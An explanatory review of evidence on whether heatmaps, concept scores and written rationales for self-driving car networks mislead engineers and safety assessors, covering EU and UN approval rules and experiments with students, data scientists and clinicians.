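# Overtrust in plausible explanations of driving networks: evidence on engineers and safety assessors

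## What does a reviewer of a driving network see, and what is being decided?

A driving network is a neural network that plans a car's path or controls the car, using sensor data or a description of the scene. Training on recorded or simulated driving sets the millions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and nobody can tell why the car braked by reading them. Developers therefore produce explanations, which are images, scores or sentences offered as an account of why the network did what it did. Safety engineers and outside assessors may then treat an explanation as evidence that the network is sound. Researchers have run many experiments on whether explanations help people judge such systems better, but they have mostly tested lay people, physicians and data scientists, and seldom anyone whose job is to approve a car.

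An assessor is a person independent of the development team who judges whether the case for the car's safety holds. Suppose an engineer shows an assessor a clip in which a car nears a junction in light rain, a woman steps off the kerb, and the car brakes and stops short of her. The engineer then replays the clip with a coloured overlay that leaves most of the street dark and puts a bright patch on the woman. The file under review includes the claim that the network brakes for pedestrians, with this clip listed as evidence. The assessor has to decide whether the clip supports that claim.

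Without the overlay, the assessor knows only that the car braked once while a pedestrian was in front of it. The overlay is meant to show that the car braked because of the pedestrian. Even if that is correct, the claim also covers people who are not in the clip, such as a child at dusk or a man who steps out between two vans. So the assessor has to check both the inference from the highlighted patch to the cause of this stop and the inference from this stop to the network's behaviour across its whole operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and lighting for which the manufacturer wants approval.

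### Heatmaps, concept readouts and rationales

How much a reviewer has to rely on an explanation depends on how the developer built the system. In a modular design, separate components detect objects, locate the car, plan a path and steer, so an engineer can check whether a pedestrian was on the list of objects that reached the planner. An end-to-end network learns to turn sensor input into control commands as a single task. According to *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024), errors in a modular system accumulate from one component to the next. End-to-end training avoids some of this by tuning the whole system for driving, but engineers lose the intermediate results that made faults easy to trace.

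A heatmap, or saliency map, is an image overlay marking the parts of the input that some method scores as important to the output. One common method uses gradients: the software takes one output *y*, such as the braking command, and works backward through the network to find how much *y* would change if each pixel *x*ᵢ changed slightly. In the simplest version, each pixel's score is the size of that derivative, |∂*y*/∂*x*ᵢ|, and high scores get bright colours. Other methods cover up patches of the image and record how the output changes, or display the attention weights that some networks compute. The simple gradient score drops the direction of the effect, so a bright patch on the woman means only that the braking command was sensitive to those pixels, whether they pushed the network towards braking or driving on.

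A concept readout is a score for something a person can name, such as "pedestrian on the road ahead". Developers collect scenes with and without the concept, then train a small classifier to tell them apart using only the driving network's internal activity. A high score means that the information is present somewhere inside the network, but the braking command may not depend on it. Some designers make the network compute its driving commands from the named concepts, so that the commands do depend on them, but this usually makes the network somewhat less flexible.

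A rationale is a reason for a driving action in ordinary language, such as "The car is stopping because a pedestrian is crossing." Either the driving system produces it along with the action, or a second model writes it afterwards from the video and the car's motion. The models often learn to write rationales from examples that people wrote. Omeiza and Kunze's *Explainability*, practical guidance for the car industry on the University of York's website, mentions driving datasets with handcrafted explanations. A model trained on such explanations learns what a person would say about a scene, and a person who annotates a video has no access to the network that drove the car.

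An explanation is plausible if it looks right to a person, whatever the network did inside, and faithful if it reports what caused the network's output. In an invented example, much of a network's braking footage came from a proving ground where the actors always stepped out beside a yellow post, and the network learned to brake for the post. The post is a spurious cue, a feature the network relies on although it has no real connection to the task. The assessor's clip shows a pedestrian crossing near a yellow bollard at the kerb. A second model processes the clip and outputs the explanation that the car stopped because a pedestrian was crossing. Everyone in the room would find this plausible, but it is not faithful, because the network braked for the bollard. An engineer could find this out by editing the video. The car still stops when the pedestrian is removed, but drives on when the bollard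 is removed and the pedestrian is left in. A heatmap of the same scene can also mislead if its highlighted patch is coarse enough to cover both the pedestrian and the bollard.

Researchers test faithfulness and plausibility in different ways. Omeiza and Kunze describe quantitative tests for faithfulness, such as changing the input and observing what happens, much as the engineer does with the bollard. Researchers assess plausibility, trust and intelligibility through user studies, which Omeiza and Kunze report are the method mostly used in autonomous driving. An assessor who hears that a method "performed well in evaluation" should therefore ask which kind of evaluation it was, since viewers may rate a method highly even if no one has tested whether its explanations match what the network does.

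In the experiments, "trust" can also mean any of three measurements. Confidence is what a person reports, typically a rating of how sure they are that the system, or their own verdict on it, is right. Reliance is what the person does, such as following the system's advice, signing the file or dropping a test from the plan. Accuracy is how often the person's verdict is correct. An explanation can raise confidence without changing accuracy. Overtrust is confidence or reliance beyond what the system's real performance, or the evidence for it, warrants. It can't be diagnosed from a rating alone, because one also has to know how good the network really was, and in a real approval that is still in question. To solve this, experimenters use a planted defect, a flaw they deliberately put into a network or review package so that they can count who finds it.

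### Who reviews, and what reaches them

The first person to judge the evidence is the engineer who builds the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. This engineer sees more than anyone else will, including the training data, the failed runs, and the heatmaps that highlighted something irrelevant, such as a tree. The engineer can also rerun the network on an altered clip within minutes, and picks the examples that go in the file. Even an honest engineer wants clips in which the pedestrian is easy to see and the overlay is easy to read, and explanations look best on those clips.

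An internal safety reviewer works for the same company but outside the project. The reviewer gets the draft safety case and can ask colleagues for the rest, but only for material the reviewer knows or suspects exists. Under Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, the European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, the manufacturer must show that it carries out periodic independent internal audits (the regulation gives every two years as an example). Those audits check whether the company follows its own safety processes, so a company could pass one even if its network brakes for yellow posts.

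The independent assessor is the reviewer furthest removed from the network. In the EU this is the national approval authority or a technical service, a testing body that acts on its behalf. The rules divide the manufacturer's documentation into a short information document, a formal package that the authority keeps, and confidential analysis that stays with the manufacturer but is open to inspection, for instance on site. Because the documentation has to be brief, the manufacturer selects what to include. The assessor has more say over tests. The authority chooses which of the manufacturer's described functions to test on a track, observes the car in real traffic, and can add its own scenarios. The model report form has a heading for why the assessor selected those test scenarios, but none for how the manufacturer selected the examples in its file.

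So in practice, an independent assessor does not work for the development team and is not obliged to reach a particular verdict. The evidence is much less independent, because the team has produced and arranged most of it. Researchers and regulators in several fields have tried to change this. In blinded review, the organisers withhold information likely to bias the reviewer until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. In adversarial review, someone is assigned to argue or show that the safety claim is false.

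The EU text also specifies how assessors check the manufacturer's argument. Spot checks must establish that the reasoning behind the safety concept is "understandable and logical" and that the manufacturer has implemented the concept in the system's functions. A clear heatmap helps make the reasoning seem understandable and logical, whether or not the heatmap is faithful. The implementation check and the driving tests are the protection against a plausible explanation of a bad network. Assessors must have the technical knowledge their task requires, in particular competence in ISO 26262, which covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, and ISO/PAS 21448, which covers hazards from a function that works as designed but is inadequate for road conditions. The clause does not mention machine learning. An authority could read it into "technical knowledge", but an assessor can formally qualify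 without ever having seen a heatmap fail. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which amended the rules in March to open the way for automated valet parking in unlimited numbers, left these provisions unchanged.

The newest rules put still more weight on the safety case. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, which include a requirement for audited safety management systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the safety case as central to the draft rules, under which the manufacturer submits claims, arguments and evidence, and the authority may require demonstrations, audits or further tests. The version for countries that approve vehicles before sale,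 UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. Under a notice that the United Nations (2026) circulated on 30 July, it becomes law unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object by the end of January 2027.

Under No. 185, assessors must chiefly examine test evidence. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, written by a company with a commercial interest in the subject because it sells testing tools, quotes a clause under which assessors verify the suitability of the tests "in terms of coverage, consistency, and relevance". These criteria make sense for a set of driving scenarios but are hard to apply to a handful of heatmaps. The UN working group has "end-to-end systems" on the agenda for its session of 7–11 December 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. In the United States, as Sidley notes, manufacturers certify their own vehicles,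 so no federal assessor reviews a car before it goes on sale.

### The case for explanations in safety work

Approval rests mostly on tests, but a test shows only what the car did in scenarios someone thought of. A network that has learned the wrong cue will pass every test in which the wrong cue and the right one appear together. The argument for also using explanations is that knowing what the network responds to would let a reviewer predict where it will fail next.

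Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, a systematic review of the field, make the fullest version of this case. Learned networks now dominate perception and planning because they perform better than the alternatives, but their opacity makes faults harder to identify, and the established safety standards did not have them in view. Explanations, on this account, let developers debug and let regulators audit and certify. After an accident they make it possible to trace what happened and to judge whether the company took due care. The review sorts the methods by what they contribute:

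- interpretable design, in which people can follow the model's own workings;
- surrogate models, simpler stand-ins that imitate the network;
- monitoring of the system as it runs;
- auxiliary explanations, which add information for people to read;
- interpretable validation, which uses explanations in testing.

Only some of these produce a highlighted patch like the one the assessor sees. Kuznietsov and colleagues call explanation a "necessary element" among many and say that it cannot make a system trustworthy on its own.

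Atakishiyev and colleagues observe that most work on explaining end-to-end driving has aimed at public trust and transparency, and they argue that explanations can also serve the safety analysis itself. They add that automotive researchers had not yet rigorously explored the benefits or the consequences. Omeiza and Kunze start from accountability. When a car does harm, they argue, somebody must be able to call for an account of what it perceived, planned and did, and they list system auditors, accident investigators and insurers among the people who need one. They also describe explanations as key to building trust. A manufacturer benefits when people trust its cars more, but an assessor wants that trust only if the car deserves it. Kuznietsov and colleagues are more careful on this point and speak of calibrating trust to what the vehicle can do.

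These are arguments about what explanations ought to provide. Kuznietsov and colleagues derive the need for them largely from two general lists of requirements for trustworthy AI, the European Commission's ethics guidelines and the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST. They assume that an auditor who receives an explanation will audit better. That assumption is safer for developers than for assessors. A developer who sees a heatmap highlight a bollard can edit the bollard out and run the network again, and loses an afternoon if the heatmap was wrong. The assessor with the clip of the woman at the kerb has the heatmap and the engineer's word for what it means. Because the heatmap highlights the woman, it gives the assessor no reason to suspect the bollard and ask for the same test.

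## Do explanations raise confidence whether or not they are correct?

To test whether explanations cause overtrust, experimenters decide in advance which of an AI system's answers will be wrong. They show the answers to some people with explanations and to others without, then compare the two groups' confidence, reliance and accuracy. Most participants were students or people who sign up for online studies, and they judged things like song contests, pet photos and job applicants, not vehicles. The results are a fair guide to how people respond to explanations they can't verify, but they apply less well to assessors who have test reports and weeks to read them.

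"Correct" can mean three things: the system's answer can be right or wrong, the explanation can be faithful or unfaithful, and its content can be true or false of the scene. In the bollard example, stopping was right and "a pedestrian was crossing" was true, but the explanation was unfaithful. Most experiments vary only one of these, and the results depend on which one they vary.

### Explanations with nothing behind them

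Eiband and colleagues (2019) tested "placebic" explanations, which have the form of a reason but convey no information. A driving equivalent would be "The car braked because its planning software selected braking." *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) summarizes that work and reports that placebic explanations can affect trust about as much as real ones.

Spillner and colleagues then tried explanations that had content, all of it baseless. They asked 80 people to judge from the lyrics and a 20-second clip whether each of ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries had finished first or last. Participants could change their answers after seeing verdicts that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had actually set these verdicts themselves, so that half were right. For 40 participants, each verdict came with a paragraph in which ChatGPT justified it with a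 line of the lyrics that the researchers had picked at random.

The explanation paragraphs didn't make people follow the AI more. When it disagreed with them, participants in both groups switched to its answer only about 8% of the time. Seven people who saw explanations changed at least one answer, compared with ten who didn't see them. The group with explanations reported slightly more trust, with a median of −0.22 against −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2, but only 31 of the 80 participants filled in the trust questionnaire. None of these differences was significant. Participants had also committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, which may have made them less likely to change it.

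The researchers had told participants that the AI had access only to the artist, country and lyrics, yet some explanations praised the singer's delivery or the tempo. No participant pointed this out in their comments, and only two of the 23 who commented on plausibility called the explanations implausible. An assessor could likewise check a driving rationale against the network's inputs. If the rationale mentions a siren and the car has no microphone, it can't be a faithful account of what the network did.

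### What a good explanation looks like

Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed 60 students 40 photos of cats and dogs with labels supposedly from a classifier. The labels were right 95% of the time for some students and 70% for others. One group saw only the labels. Another also saw red boxes over features a person would use, such as eyes, ears and snout. A third saw the boxes over the background or nondescript patches of fur instead. Afterwards the students predicted whether the classifier would get each of 50 new photos right, and estimated its accuracy as a percentage.

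Students who saw the odd boxes underestimated the classifier's accuracy, whichever accuracy level they had observed. Students who saw the sensible boxes rated it about as accurate as students who saw none. With roughly ten students for each combination of boxes and accuracy, the study could have missed a modest boost from the sensible boxes. There was no real classifier and the researchers drew all the boxes by hand, so the sensible boxes were no more faithful than the odd ones, and the students were reacting to how the explanation looked.

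More than one study has found that explanations do not always raise trust. Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Modeling Reliance on XAI Indicating Its Purpose and Attention*, analysed the answers of 209 people recruited online. Each judged 50 images with help from an AI, deciding either whether a body shape was obese or whether a face was drowsy. Some saw heatmaps that an earlier group had found easy to interpret, some saw heatmaps that group had found hard to interpret, and some saw none. In the drowsiness task, which was harder, showing a heatmap lowered trust among people who had to accept or reject the AI's answers, though trust rose with how interpretable the heatmap was. The researchers had to modify their original statistical model because it did not fit the data, so the pattern is more believable than any single effect.

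Some of those heatmaps were hard to interpret because the networks focused on marginal details. This happened when Maehigashi and colleagues trained networks on images with the backgrounds left in, so the team removed the backgrounds to get networks with clearer heatmaps. Participants who distrusted the confusing heatmaps were therefore reacting, at least in part, to a real weakness in the networks, which is what explanations are supposed to help people do.

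For an assessor this is only partly reassuring, because the manufacturer chooses the examples in its file and can leave out the confusing heatmaps.

### Wrong answers that come with reasons

In a 2026 hiring experiment, people's ratings stayed closer to an algorithm's wrong scores when they were also shown explanations. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, asked 218 people to rate from 0 to 100% how well six applicants fitted an office job. Participants saw each applicant's CV and the algorithm's score, which was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as final grade and English skills, had raised or lowered the score. For the low scores, the researchers distorted the charts as well. In one, an applicant with an above-average grade and fluent English appeared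 to lose points for both. The researchers expected people to catch the mistake by comparing the chart with the CV.

People with charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people without them, but the charts made no difference when the scores were accurate. People with charts also rated their understanding of the algorithm higher, at 3.04 on a five-point scale compared with 2.58. The two groups reported about the same trust, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown the change in behavior.

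The effect was small, with a correlation of −.17 between having a chart and distance from the wrong score. The analysis was exploratory, although the researchers had noted beforehand that explanations might convince people instead of informing them. The paper reports p < .001 for the interaction between charts and accuracy, but its statistic, F(1, 216) = 7.40, corresponds to a p-value of about .007, which is still significant. About two-fifths of the participants had recruiting experience, which did not change the result.

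Danry and colleagues found a similar pattern with news headlines in a 2024 online experiment with 1,192 participants. An AI labelled headlines as true or false, and some labels were deliberately wrong. Wrong labels moved people's beliefs further in the wrong direction when a deceptive explanation accompanied them, and deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. Explanations that did not logically support the label were less persuasive, so participants did respond to the content, specifically to whether the reasoning held together.

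Heatmaps and written explanations don't have the same effect. The best direct comparison is *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), which tested 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but mostly did not specialise in them. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, for which an AI suggested a finding such as pneumonia. Twenty suggestions came alone, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The AI was right 70% of the time. Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was clinically true, not how faithful it was to the network.

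Across all cases, the four formats led to about the same accuracy. But when the AI was wrong, participants who had only a written explanation were right less often than those with a heatmap (by 6.2 points) or with both (by 7.3 points). Participants did worst when a wrong suggestion came with a written explanation whose content was comparatively accurate. In those cases they were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than when they had no explanation. Yet they liked written explanations best, and they judged the system with heatmaps to be 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the same network produced the suggestions for both.

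A factually accurate explanation can therefore do harm if it supports a wrong answer. The rationale "The car is continuing because the pedestrian is standing on the kerb" may be true, but if the pedestrian is a child looking at a ball in the road, it makes a dangerous decision look well reasoned.

In another online experiment, reported in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024), people who trusted the AI more, and were more satisfied with its explanations, generally performed worse. The 136 participants answered questions about short texts with help from an AI that was right half the time. The explanations were either written reasons or highlighted words chosen by people or software. One highlighting method, integrated gradients, got the lowest ratings for helpfulness and trust, but its users scored highest. The two groups without explanations also did better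 than people who saw some of the common types, including ChatGPT's text, though the overall differences between groups were not significant.

The AI's error rate explains part of this, since distrusting a system that is wrong half the time is a good strategy. Experimenters set error rates this high because they need enough mistakes to study. A driving network that reaches an assessor will make far fewer mistakes, so an assessor who reviews a hundred clips may never see one, and has much less chance to learn when to distrust the network.

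### Heatmaps that are partly right

The experiments so far either used explanations that were simply sound or unsound, or had raters score their content. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set faithfulness at exact levels. They also chose a task where common sense didn't help, unlike telling cats from dogs, which people can do without an explanation.

Each of the 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, saw a wiggly line of 200 points to which the researchers had added a peak or a valley 30 points long. A supposed AI put lines with a peak in class A and lines with a valley in class B. Random wiggles of about the same size hid the added feature, so a heatmap along the line marked where to look, but participants still had to work out that a peak meant A. To make an explanation less faithful, the researchers slid the highlighted stretch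 sideways until only 85, 70 or 55% of it covered the real feature. Participants practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's answer each time, and then predicted its answer for 20 more. Guessing would get half of them right.

| Heatmap covering the real feature | Participants | Correct predictions | Could describe the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
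| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

At 70% faithfulness and below, participants were close to guessing. The researchers could not tell whether lowering faithfulness from 100% to 85% made predictions worse, because the plausible change ranged from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Even with fully faithful heatmaps, only 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, and many others stayed near chance. Across the four groups, another 23 people described only the highlighting when asked what pattern the AI used, for instance that it "focused on the hot areas". A safety file that records only that the network attended to the pedestrian also leaves out the pattern the network used.

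As the heatmaps became less faithful, people's sense of understanding fell much more slowly than their performance. With fully faithful heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. This fell to 40% at 70% faithfulness and 37% at 55%, although the 55% group performed little better than chance. People's ratings of the explanations correlated with their actual performance only when the heatmaps were fully faithful, and then only weakly to moderately (correlations of .28 to .43).

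Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing the argument for explanations in safety work, which is that a reviewer who knows what a network responds to can predict what it will do next. Participants had an easy version of that task, with a single rule and 20 practice rounds that included the answers. But every group saw heatmaps, so the experiment can't show whether heatmaps raised confidence. The supposed AI was also always right, so nobody saw a faithful heatmap of a network following a spurious cue. Baer and colleagues list that case as a question for further work.

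### A paradox that did not survive revision

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments. The first version, which appeared in April 2026 as *The Persuasion Paradox*, claimed that explanations persuade people without helping them. An August revision kept the most striking figures but reported that the difference between them narrowly missed statistical significance, and dropped the claim. The current version, from November, presents the same results as evidence that the best kind of support depends on the task.

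All participants were students with STEM backgrounds. Two experiments used puzzles in the style of Raven's matrices, where a person works out which abstract shape completes a grid. In the first, 27 master's students answered each puzzle, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, and could revise their answer at each stage. The explanation was either a paragraph written by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap made by covering parts of the image.

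The explanations raised the students' confidence without making them more accurate. In the 206 cases where a student's first answer differed from the AI's, accuracy depended on whether the AI was right. When it was wrong, students were right about 34% of the time after seeing its answer, and reading the explanation did not change that. When it was right, their accuracy fell from 65% after seeing the answer to 62% after reading the explanation.

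In the second experiment, 100 students each saw ten hard puzzles, and the AI answered six of them correctly. The researchers measured error recovery, meaning how often a student ended up with the right answer when the AI's was wrong. Error recovery was 16.2% for students who saw written explanations and 37.5% for students who saw the probability the AI gave to each option. Taken alone, those figures suggest that explanations make people less likely to correct the AI's mistakes.

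But the test gave p = .055, so if the kinds of support made no real difference, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance in 5.5% of experiments. That is just above the conventional 5% threshold, so the result doesn't establish an effect, and it doesn't show that explanations are harmless either. The researchers had not calculated beforehand how many participants they would need, and each student saw only four wrong answers. The test also compared explanations with probabilities, so even a smaller p-value would not show that explanations made people do worse than they would have with the AI's answer alone.

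In the third experiment, 80 students answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, again with an AI that was right on six. This time, explanations written by a language model led to the highest accuracy and error recovery, ahead of expert-written explanations and probabilities. The probabilities gave little warning of errors because the model often assigned very high probabilities to its wrong answers. The paper reports the same test statistic, H(3) = 22.30, for both accuracy and error recovery. One of these is probably a copying error, since two different measures are unlikely to match to two decimal places.

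Anyone who cites the April version of this paper for the claim that explanations stop people from noticing errors is relying on a claim that has since been dropped. This doesn't overturn the wider evidence.

### When an explanation makes checking cheap

In 2023 Vasconcelos and colleagues reported experiments in which people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer quick to check, people followed wrong advice less often than when they had only the answer. The benefit disappeared when the explanation took as much effort to check as solving the maze. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the consequences of being wrong, and that overreliance is often a choice to save effort.

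Making an explanation easy to check isn't enough by itself to prevent overtrust, though. In the hiring experiment, an applicant's grade and English skills were on the same page as the chart that got them wrong, and people with the charts still did worse. In a maze, a false path runs into a wall, which is obvious once you look. A chart that undervalues a good grade looks like a harsh opinion, and people may defer to it.

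An assessor faces a further difficulty that is absent from the maze and LSAT tasks. In those tasks, the explanation is an argument that the answer is right, and the reader can verify the answer by checking the steps, without knowing how the AI works. An explanation of a driving network is a claim about what caused the output, and an assessor can't test that by watching the video again. Rerunning the network on an altered scene, as the engineer did with the bollard, would be the equivalent of following the path through the maze. The maze experiments are therefore a reason for optimism when a developer gives an assessor a heatmap and a tool for editing the clip, but they offer little encouragement when the heatmap comes in a PDF.

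### Is the claim too strong?

The best-supported finding is that explanations seldom make people more accurate than the AI's answer alone does. Pafla and colleagues cite a meta-review that found only nine suitable studies among hundreds, and no significant gain from adding explanations. The exceptions, such as the LSAT questions and the mazes, are tasks in which a reader can follow the reasoning to the answer. The hiring experiment and Baer and colleagues' work with heatmaps both indicate that people feel they understand more than they do.

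The evidence is more mixed on whether explanations make people follow wrong answers. Explanations had this effect for hiring scores and headlines, as did written reasons for X-ray findings. They did not have it for Eurovision songs, and in the mazes they made people less likely to follow wrong answers. The effect seems to depend on how easily people can judge the answer for themselves and how plausible the explanation looks. Written explanations appear riskier than heatmaps.

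Incorrect explanations do not always raise confidence. Participants trusted a system less when the boxes were on the grass behind the dog, and fewer claimed to understand the AI when its heatmap was shifted off the feature. The evidence suggests that confidence depends on how plausible an explanation looks, and that unfaithfulness lowers it only when it makes the explanation look wrong. That is still a serious problem for safety assessment, because a network that brakes for a bollard beside a pedestrian can produce a heatmap with nothing visibly wrong in it.

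## Are experts harder to mislead?

Most people in the experiments so far were students or online volunteers, while safety engineers and assessors are professionals. Professionals could be harder to mislead for two reasons. Someone who knows machine learning may know what an explanation can't show. Someone who knows the task, as a radiologist knows chest X-rays, may notice that the system's answer is wrong regardless of the explanation. In the experiments, both kinds of knowledge helped a little, but many experts still followed wrong answers.

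When experts accept a wrong answer, the explanation is not always to blame. Wrong answers influence people even when they come without reasons, so an experiment can only show that the explanation misled participants if some of them see the wrong answer alone. Several well-known studies of professionals have no such group. In the studies that do, the wrong answer causes most of the harm, and adding an explanation neither increases nor reduces it much.

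### People who know machine learning

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched data scientists at a large technology company use explanation tools. The researchers drew a list of common problems in machine-learning work from six pilot interviews, then built an example of each into a task for 11 participants. Each participant got 1994 census data, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, a tutorial, and one of two tools. One tool was a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature (age, education and so on), so its charts show the model itself. The other, SHAP, explains models that people can't read directly by splitting a prediction into the average prediction plus a credit for each feature. Each credit is the average change in the prediction when that feature is added to the others, taken over every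 possible order.

Four of the problems were flaws in the data. For example, the researchers had overwritten the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, so the model's income predictions spiked at that age. Four of the 11 participants noticed this. One participant noticed that three job categories were the same one under different names. Three noticed that two features both recorded education, and three noticed the arbitrary bands for working hours. Participants made 11 of 44 possible detections, even though the researchers gave credit for any mention of confusion or suspicion. They still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant who saw the spike at 38 said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

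They did much better on general questions about machine learning. Ten of the 11 doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work today, and eight saw that explanations of 20 mistakes were too few to show how to improve the model. So they knew the general pitfalls, but most did not spot a specific flaw shown on a chart.

The same team then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw real charts, and the rest saw charts with the feature names swapped so that the least important features appeared the most important. People with the scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they did take in some of the content. But they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable, and they rated the model about as ready for deployment. Across all groups, roughly two-thirds gave a rating above neutral. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the score on a chart of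 a single prediction stood for, and 1.9% could do so for the other charts.

Experience helped somewhat. People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and gave lower deployment ratings. The correlations between experience and confidence are −.17 and −.27, so experience accounts for about 3% and 7% of the variation, though Kaur and colleagues call these links strong. One participant with two months' experience distrusted the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years' saw no "red flags" in scrambled charts.

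Everyone in that survey saw charts, so it can't show whether people would have judged the model better without them. *Interpretability Gone Bad*, a follow-up by Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), added a control group that used an ordinary programming notebook. The other participants also had charts or an interactive dashboard. All 119 participants worked in machine learning or had experience with it, and they answered five multiple-choice questions about a similar income model.

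| Explanation tool | Participants | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None built in | 25 | 59.2% | 19.7 min |
| Additive model charts | 24 | 44.2% | 3.9 min |
| SHAP charts | 25 | 42.4% | 4.6 min |
| Microsoft dashboard | 22 | 40.9% | 3.3 min |
| Google dashboard | 23 | 41.7% | 4.6 min |

Two of the five options on each question counted as correct, so random guessing would have scored 40%. People with explanation tools scored barely higher. Those with the additive model did not do meaningfully better than the rest, although its charts are faithful by construction. The researchers argue that people settle for an answer that seems good enough, and can quickly find one in a chart. Their exploratory analysis suggested that experience with machine learning or with such tools did not prevent this.

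People in the control group could open the chart as a hint for at least one question, and they used about three hints each, twice as many as people with static charts. So the experiment partly compares people who had to request an explanation with people who were shown one from the start.

The researchers had also recruited on social media and messaging platforms, which may have brought in people who exaggerated their experience. When Kaur's group recruited that way for a later study, many volunteers who scored well on a test of AI knowledge turned out to know little and to be using generative AI during the sessions. Such participants would move every group's results in the 2024 experiment closer to chance, but wouldn't by themselves produce a gap of 15 points or more.

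For that later study, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues changed their recruitment and compared 12 experts with 11 novices, all aged 21 to 30. The participants explored data on the sinking of the *Titanic* with SHAP available, then answered ten questions. Novices built their account of the data around the SHAP charts. Experts began with their own hypotheses, used SHAP as one check among several, and often ignored it. Novices scored 80.9% and experts 74.2%, but with groups this small the uncertainty on that gap is about seven points, so the novices may not be better. The experts' caution didn't visibly make them more accurate.

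Some of the experts' scepticism was misplaced. Several saw odd results that came from the data or the model, blamed SHAP, and trusted it less. Only two correctly told the problems apart. An engineer with the same habit might see a heatmap highlight the yellow bollard and conclude that the heatmap is noisy. That reaction has some basis, since *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points out that the same data and model can yield different explanations. But here the engineer would be dismissing the only evidence that the network relies on a spurious cue.

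Knowing about AI can also change the reason for overtrust without removing it. Ehsan and colleagues showed people with and without an AI background three kinds of explanation of a software agent's actions: sentences that gave a justification, sentences that gave none, and bare Q-values, the agent's numerical estimates of how much future reward each action would bring. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) reports that both groups trusted the numbers too much. People with an AI background associated numbers with logical, algorithmic thinking even when they did not fully understand them. People without one thought the agent must be intelligent because they could not understand the numbers. A concept readout is also a bare number, so a score of 0.94 for "pedestrian on the road ahead" could impress an engineer and an assessor for different reasons.

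Some practitioners interviewed for *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2023) distrusted the output of explanation tools and would not use them where the stakes were high. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers at nine news organisations rarely prioritised explanations because daily operations came first. These interviews are evidence that not all professionals are credulous, but they record attitudes, and the experiments give reason to doubt that scepticism leads to better judgements.

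### People who know the task

Doctors have taken part in more of these experiments than any other profession. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Each participant received six correct suggestions and two wrong ones. Human experts wrote all the suggestions, but labels attributed them to either an AI or an experienced radiologist. Because people wrote the advice, the results don't depend on how good AI was at the time.

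In a study by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists did 40.1% better with right suggestions than with wrong ones, and other doctors did 37.5% better. Task expertise helped, but 28% of radiologists still missed the diagnosis both times the suggestion was wrong, compared with 42% of the other doctors. Another 28% of radiologists got both of these cases right, compared with 17% of the others. The study did not test explanations, and everyone received advice, so it doesn't show how much worse wrong advice is than none.

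Jabbour and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2023) made both of the missing comparisons in an experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who judged whether patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. In some cases they saw predictions from an AI that relied on a spurious cue, such as a patient's age. Without AI they were right 73.0% of the time. The biased predictions lowered this by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 points when shown with heatmaps. The heatmaps could have exposed the problem, since they highlighted parts of the X-ray that were irrelevant to the diagnosis. But the 2.3-point improvement from adding them was not statistically significant, and the data were consistent with anything from a small further loss to a gain of about seven points.

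This result is more worrying for safety assessment than most because the clinicians had a visible clue and mostly didn't use it. The students who saw boxes drawn over the background of pet photos did notice that something was wrong. But they were judging how good the AI was, while the clinicians were trying to diagnose a patient and had no particular reason to inspect the AI.

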